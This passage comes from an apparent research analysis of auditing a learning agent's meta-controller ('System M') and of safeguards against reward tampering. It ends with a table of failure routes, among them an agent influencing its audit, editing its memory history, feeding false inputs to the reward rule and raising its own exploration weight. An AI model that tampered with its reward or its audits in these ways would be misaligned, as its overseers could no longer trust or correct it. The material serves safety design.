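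Outside tests can show that a drive no longer leads to learning, but not which part of the agent is responsible. Dupoux and colleagues suggest auditing System M, the meta-controller in their proposed architecture, and letting people intervene in it or constrain it. They acknowledge a conflict between adaptability and control, since an agent with more freedom to explore is harder to keep to its intended objectives.

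The paper does not explain how an audit would work, but its design would make part of one fairly easy. System M reads only a few summary signals and follows a fixed table, so an auditor could record every signal and switch, and compare long periods of exploration with the results of separate tests. If System M kept the robot exploring for a week because prediction errors were high, and the robot's predictions had not improved, the auditor would have reason to suspect a noisy television or a false signal. The paper also calls for testing System M by itself, to see how efficiently it switches between ways of learning when the environment changes.

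The signals come from the parts of the agent that learn, so a fixed table does not make them trustworthy. The auditor's tests also need the same protection as the reward, because an agent that plans ahead has a reason to influence the audit's result if that result decides whether it may keep exploring.

The table matches the safeguards to the five depths of control. Two of the safeguards, scoring plans by the current formula and counting visits from the full history, come from the analysis of reward tampering.

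| What the agent changes | Safeguards that help | What can still get past them |
|---|---|---|
| Its situation | Valuing only useful information; potential-based form; the task constraint | Errors in estimating what is useful; an agent still far from the best policy; noise that costs the task nothing |
| Its goals | Rescoring old attempts by the new standard; outside tests of skill | Easier goals that raise the score on skills nobody tests |
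| The weight β | The task constraint; a weight the agent cannot reach | Long periods before the first task reward; a configurator that learns to raise the weight |
| Memory or needs | Counting from the full history; model-based utility; Everitt and Hutter's restriction; potential-based form | An edited history; a wrong model of the world; learners that respond to the immediate reward |
| The reward rule | A fixed rule; scoring plans by today's formula; an audit of the meta-controller | False inputs to an unchanged rule; mistakes in the rule that nobody can correct |
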